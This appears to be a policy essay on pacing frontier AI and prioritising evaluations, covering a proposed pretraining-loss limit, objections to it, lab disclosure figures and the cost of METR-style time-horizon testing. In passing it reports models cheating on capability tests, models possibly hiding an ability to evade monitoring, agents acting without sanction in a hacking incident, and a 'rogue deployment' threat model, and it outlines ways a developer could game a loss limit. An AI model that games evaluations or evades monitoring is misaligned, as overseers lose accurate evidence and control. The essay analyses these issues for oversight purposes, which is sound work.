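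The time left before models reach that range depends almost entirely on which rate continues. Starting from 0.8, OpenAI would get there in eight or nine months at the pace METR has measured since February 2026, and in about five years at the earlier pace. If the recent fall came partly from a backlog of delayed improvements, as gw suggests, averaging over the longer period gives about two years. Setting a limit of this kind requires a series of measurements, but understanding why the slope recently changed is just as important.

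Pachocki did not say what the first limit would be or when it would begin, so the trend has not yet restricted any training run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural measure to track and base limits on. Another METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the idea was much better than limiting compute alone, since much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

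### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in December but argued against using loss as the only limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, details the three objections.

A limit on a model's loss would not account for capabilities gained through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. The limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

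A developer could also deliberately raise its model's loss without weakening the model, and Kaplan thinks this would take almost no resources. Suppose the developer trained the model to give 10% of its probability to nonsense at every step, while keeping its other predictions in the same proportions. The probability of each correct piece of text would fall to 90% of its previous value. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. At the recent pace, that would hide about eight months of progress, and the developer could probably undo the change with little effort in later training.

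Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share some of these concerns. They think later training alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could build better systems despite the limit. If so, Kaplan's first objection would be very serious.

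As an example of gaming, Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would easily notice that trick, but subtler cases are harder to judge because a company might have a legitimate reason to change its tokenizer or train a model to predict several pieces of text at once. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to try to bring out any ability that a company has hidden. In his proposal, Pachocki did not say who would judge such cases.

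Even honest companies would need to report loss in a common unit. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 160. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 200 pieces and the other's into 300, their losses per piece are 0.80 and 0.53. Only the second company would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which would put Anthropic at a disadvantage in a simple comparison. Dividing total loss by the number of characters gives 0.16 for both models. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

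Kaplan's alternative is to track three other measures alongside loss: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The second is particularly useful because it bears on whether monitoring still works as a safeguard. But all three are harder to measure than loss. Models cheat on capability tests, a model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability, and most of the best evidence on research speed is confidential. Loss can also be measured before reinforcement learning begins, so it can give earlier warning. Using several measures would make the limit harder to game, provided that exceeding the threshold on any one of them triggers it.

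### What happens to the trend under a limit

A limit on finished models still lets researchers find better ways to train them. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused methods would build up, and that a company could catch up very quickly if the limit ended or it broke its promise. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime.

If a limit held back model capabilities while research continued, the record of past models would be a poor guide to what followed. Suppose the limit kept the best model's time horizon at 40 hours for a year while research continued at half its usual pace. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, about 1.7 doublings of improvement would have accumulated by the time the limit ended, enough to raise the horizon to around 127 hours in one step. The trend would have looked flat during that year, and anyone who used it to calculate a lead time would have badly overestimated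 how long they had.

Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's proposal, because a delay is useful unless the harm from the later catch-up outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would prefer it to restrict research on training methods as well. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose doing that more directly by capping the share of a company's compute used to improve capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year, which they consider too short on its own.

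Amodei has proposed that companies wait for a period after training a new model before using it to help build a stronger one. That would reduce AI's contribution to its own development without anyone having to agree on the right value of loss.

Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the wider problem is that nobody has worked out what pacing would mean in practice, and that unless someone does, policymakers may rush into adopting a flawed version. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow. A limit set by the leading companies could benefit them commercially, and they would control most of the data needed to show whether it was working.

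### Publishing the figures

People outside AI companies can only act on trend data they can see, and public benchmarks give them only some of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but says that such results cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside the companies.

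In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three figures for companies to report: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic published its own figures, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

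The 26% is a single measurement, so it does not show how fast the share is changing. Later figures will be comparable only if Anthropic keeps the same definition of Claude leading a piece of work. Other companies would also need to use that definition for their figures to be comparable with Anthropic's.

Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify these measurements, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Larsen and Dean also want an independent auditor to check regular reports on how companies use their compute. Audits would make the figures more trustworthy, but redactions could still limit what the public learns, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. For tracking trends, a few numbers that companies publish every quarter under fixed definitions may be more useful than a detailed report they have to redact.

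## What early measurement costs, and the case for testing misuse first

Each of METR's time-horizon evaluations takes at least a week or two. In theory the roughly 1,000 runs take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its software breaks or a task needs fixing. Several people then review any runs that look like cheating. METR doesn't have the capacity to promise full coverage, and it skips some releases entirely.

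More money may help only slowly. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. In a statement from the same period, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called evaluators "woefully under-resourced" (quoted in Haggstrom, 2026, *The situation we are in*). She wrote that they were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough and to run all the assessments that companies and governments wanted. METR's staff also have other work. During 2026, one of them spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents, and another spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research.

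### The cost of timing people

For long tasks, finding out how long people take costs far more than running a model. METR paid people $200 to $350 an hour to provide human completion times for the longest tasks in its November 2026 suite, and it formally timed only three of those tasks.

Timing three people on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of work, which costs $24,000 to $42,000 at those rates. The cost could double if half of the attempts fail, as they did in METR's 2025 study. Six attempts by an agent at the same task would cost about $2,000 if each costs 3% of what a person would charge.

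| Task length | Hours of work for three people | Cost at $200 to $350 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 | $600 to $1,050 |
| 8 hours | 24 | $4,800 to $8,400 |
| 40 hours | 120 | $24,000 to $42,000 |
| 160 hours | 480 | $96,000 to $168,000 |

The cost of timing a task rises in proportion to the task's length, and evaluators need tasks at least as long as the best model's horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the cost of timing a new set of the longest tasks grows about tenfold in a year.

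Lee, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Lee also points out that recruitment would be difficult, because many programmers would have to quit their jobs to spend several weeks on a single task.

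The researcher also warns that models may saturate a new suite before it is finished. Suppose a suite takes six months to build, and its longest tasks are four times the best horizon when work begins. If horizons double every seven months, models reach those tasks 14 months after work begins, so the finished suite is useful for eight months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it is useful for just over a month.

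Estimating task lengths is much cheaper, but the estimates can be poor. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one case from HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks. Nobody completed the contributor's task in a timed attempt, so METR's estimate rested mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor reports being completely honest, but an evaluator shouldn't have to depend on contributors' honesty.

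Rough human times may be good enough for estimating the trend. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in human times hardly changed the doubling time. The exception is an error that grows with task length. If evaluators time short tasks accurately but estimate long ones at twice their true length, the newest models will appear to have gained an extra doubling, and progress will look too fast.

### Why misuse might come first

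Someone who already wants to spread a virus or break into a hospital's computers may need only technical help from an AI system. Loss of control also depends on how the system itself tends to behave. Misuse could therefore do serious harm sooner, and the evidence for it is more direct. OpenAI's 2025 framework reflects a similar ranking.

UK AISI's results support testing misuse first. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus from scratch, compared with using the internet alone. Novices also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

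The fivefold figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a rise from 2% to 10% would be much less worrying than one from 15% to 75%. Writing a workable protocol is only one step towards making a virus. Still, AISI was measuring what real people could do with existing models, whereas its replication tests measured steps towards something no model was likely to manage in real conditions.

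Misuse tests can also inform a developer's decision to release a model's weights. AISI considers open-weight models, which anyone can download, particularly hard to safeguard, and found that their capabilities had moved considerably closer to those of closed models. If a developer releases the weights of a model that can help with a biological attack, it can't take them back. By contrast, a missing result in an autonomy series usually just makes the trend less precise.

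Early autonomy tests may also become too easy to be useful before anyone needs them for a decision. The METR researcher gives the example of ASL-4, a level of capability in Anthropic's safety policy that called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's tests could show that earlier models were below this level, but Claude Opus 4.6 did too well for them to show the same. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. The METR researcher expects that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in leading models.

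This is a serious weakness if the tests are meant to show that a model is safe. It matters less for measuring the rate of progress, because the old scores still show how quickly models reached the top of the test, which a survey of 16 people could not show.

Evaluators who wait might have better methods. According to Newsroom America, METR's November suite included more open-ended tasks, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change but called for much more work. Methods for testing a model's tendencies are even less mature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent and sees no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks, so a long series of such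 scores could turn out to be worthless.

Capability benchmarks can also become training targets. *How to game the METR plot* reports that leading models in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all with public topics. A company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. If a model passed half of those 14 tasks and this training got it through two more, its success rate in that range would rise from 50% to 64%. With the typical slope from the earlier examples, that increase would roughly double the horizon. METR's curve also uses tasks outside that range, so the real effect would be smaller. One commenter on the post replied that the exponential trend rests on six years of models and on similar results from other datasets, which are much harder to game.

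Naam's criticism of METR's extrapolations gives evaluators another reason to hesitate. If benchmark trends greatly overstate what agents can do at work, evaluators may spend time maintaining them only to get a misleading number. But the same doubt applies to any misuse test that uses written questions instead of laboratory work. Even a perfect trend would be of little use to experts who expect AI systems never to gain the abilities needed to escape human control.

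### What evaluators would lose by waiting

Some measurements are possible only early on. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial comparing how quickly experienced software developers worked with and without AI, and found that the models of the time slowed them down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes problems with the follow-up. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work. Many were also running agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each one was no longer very informative. METR now considers this method unreliable, and someone who started in 2026 could not have recovered the 2025 result.

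Time horizons are easier to reconstruct because evaluators can run many old models later. But human completion times may become harder to collect if skilled programmers become as reluctant to work without AI as the developers in METR's trial were.

Dropping autonomy tests would also weaken misuse testing. AISI measures the length of cybersecurity tasks a model can finish alone, which indicates both its autonomy and how much an attacker could delegate to it. An attacker whose AI system works unaided for days needs less skill and fewer accomplices. METR's 2025 *AI Action Plan comment* to the US government listed long-horizon autonomy among the capabilities that would amplify risks from AI.

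The overlap is much smaller in biology. A model may need only a few seconds and no tools to tell a novice why an experiment failed, so a short time horizon does not show that the model is safe. Even evaluators who track autonomy closely need separate biological tests.

Unsanctioned behaviour by agents is also no longer purely hypothetical. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the incident and wider patterns in the risks from agents at a Senate hearing in September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Cotra notes that after a wave of such incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

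Incidents like these fall well short of permanent loss of control. They also concern what agents tend to do, which a time horizon doesn't measure. But they make it harder to justify postponing autonomy testing, because how much damage an unsanctioned action can do depends partly on how long and how competently the agent can keep working.

A small repeated suite would also take much less staff time than a full autonomy evaluation. METR's October assessment of Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks. A suite of 40 tasks, each run three times, needs only 120 runs per model. If two people can run it on one model and check the results in a week, testing ten major models a year would take 20 person-weeks.

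Forty tasks are enough to measure a useful trend. If all of them are within about two doublings of the model's horizon, and success falls with length as in the earlier examples, the standard error is a little over half a doubling, about the same as the scatter between models assumed in the lead-time calculations. A company that needs to know whether one model has crossed a threshold would want a larger suite, but it could use that suite only for models near the threshold.

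### A minimum programme

Evaluators could keep an early autonomy series going while spending most of their time on misuse.

| Timing | What evaluators run | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Every major model | 40 software and cybersecurity tasks, three runs each | Autonomy trend and cyber misuse |
| Every major model | A few replication steps, in easy and hard versions | Replication trend |
| Every major model | A short biological and chemical screen, plus attempts to get past safeguards | Misuse before release |
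| Every year | Studies of novices working with and without AI | Real effect on misuse |
| Every year | An assessment of each leading company, including one test of the whole replication process | Loss of control |
| Later | Formal timing of every long task, horizons at 99% success, and a long series of propensity scores | Greater precision or better methods |

The replication steps are cheap to repeat because evaluators score them by whether the agent reaches each milestone, which doesn't require timing humans on the same tasks. The main expense is building and maintaining the test environment, so running a few steps that cover copying, obtaining computing power and keeping access would be more sustainable than running all of RepliBench every time.

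Studies of novices are too slow to run before every release. The METR researcher notes that a study on biological weapons took months, so a developer that waited for each result would often be deciding about a model it had already replaced. A short screening test can identify models that need a closer look, and the yearly study can check whether the test still predicts what people can do with a model.

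METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a template for company assessments. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically and to cover a whole company, whether or not a release is due. Tests tied to public releases could miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally. The exercise examined whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

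The suite would need new tasks every year. Evaluators might add 20, time one person on each of five 160-hour tasks, and ask experts with no financial stake in the answer to estimate how long the rest would take. Those five attempts take 800 hours and cost $160,000 to $280,000, or about twice that if half fail. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the commitments METR raised in six months. But horizons are growing tenfold a year, so evaluators could soon need tasks too long for anyone to time. They would then have to rely on expert estimates or results from real projects.

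Unlike capability tests, propensity tests can wait for better methods. METR has considered building highly realistic simulations so that models don't recognise a test, but it isn't clear that this is feasible. In the meantime, evaluators can investigate real incidents and keep records, which may be more informative than years of scores on a benchmark that models recognise.

When staff are short, the small suites should still run, and any time left for deeper work should go to misuse by default. Evaluators would change that priority if the autonomy series broke from its trend, a model came close to a threshold, or an agent caused a serious incident. Developers should keep old models, test environments and logs.

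### When postponing would be right

How long evaluators can wait depends first on the speed of progress. They have the lead time before models reach a given threshold, minus the time needed to collect a useful series of measurements and then build safeguards. For example, a threshold of 1,280 hours, about eight months of full-time work, is five doublings above the current 40-hour horizon. If the series and the safeguards each take a year, evaluators could wait 11 months if the horizon doubles every seven months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they should have started six months ago. Testing old models would shorten the year needed for the series, so postponing is safer for evaluators who know they will still have access to those models.

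The staff time early measurement takes matters most if the same few people would otherwise be testing for misuse. A government institute with one team of AI engineers might reasonably assign all of them to cybersecurity for a year, especially if the cyber tasks also measure a basic trend in autonomy. But an engineer who builds replication tests usually can't supervise work with viruses, so cancelling the replication tests may do little for biological safety. AISI has managed to study biology, cybersecurity and autonomy over the same two years.

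The hardest assumptions are about harm. Suppose a serious AI-assisted attack has a 10% chance of happening over the next few years, a loss-of-control disaster has a 1% chance, and extra testing for either would prevent 1 in 100 such events. Misuse tests would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing an attack, and autonomy tests a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a loss of control. If both cost the same, autonomy tests are the better choice only if a loss of control would be more than ten times as harmful as an attack.

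Someone who thinks loss of control could lead to human extinction will easily accept that condition, but someone who expects monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour might put the chance at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100. The disaster would then have to be 1,000 times as bad.

Assuming that both kinds of test prevent the same share of harm may overstate how much autonomy tests prevent. Developers' policies already tie required safeguards to test results on biological and cyber risks, but few written rules cover what to do when a trend gets steeper. If no developer or government would act on an early series of autonomy results, evaluators would do more good by testing for misuse.
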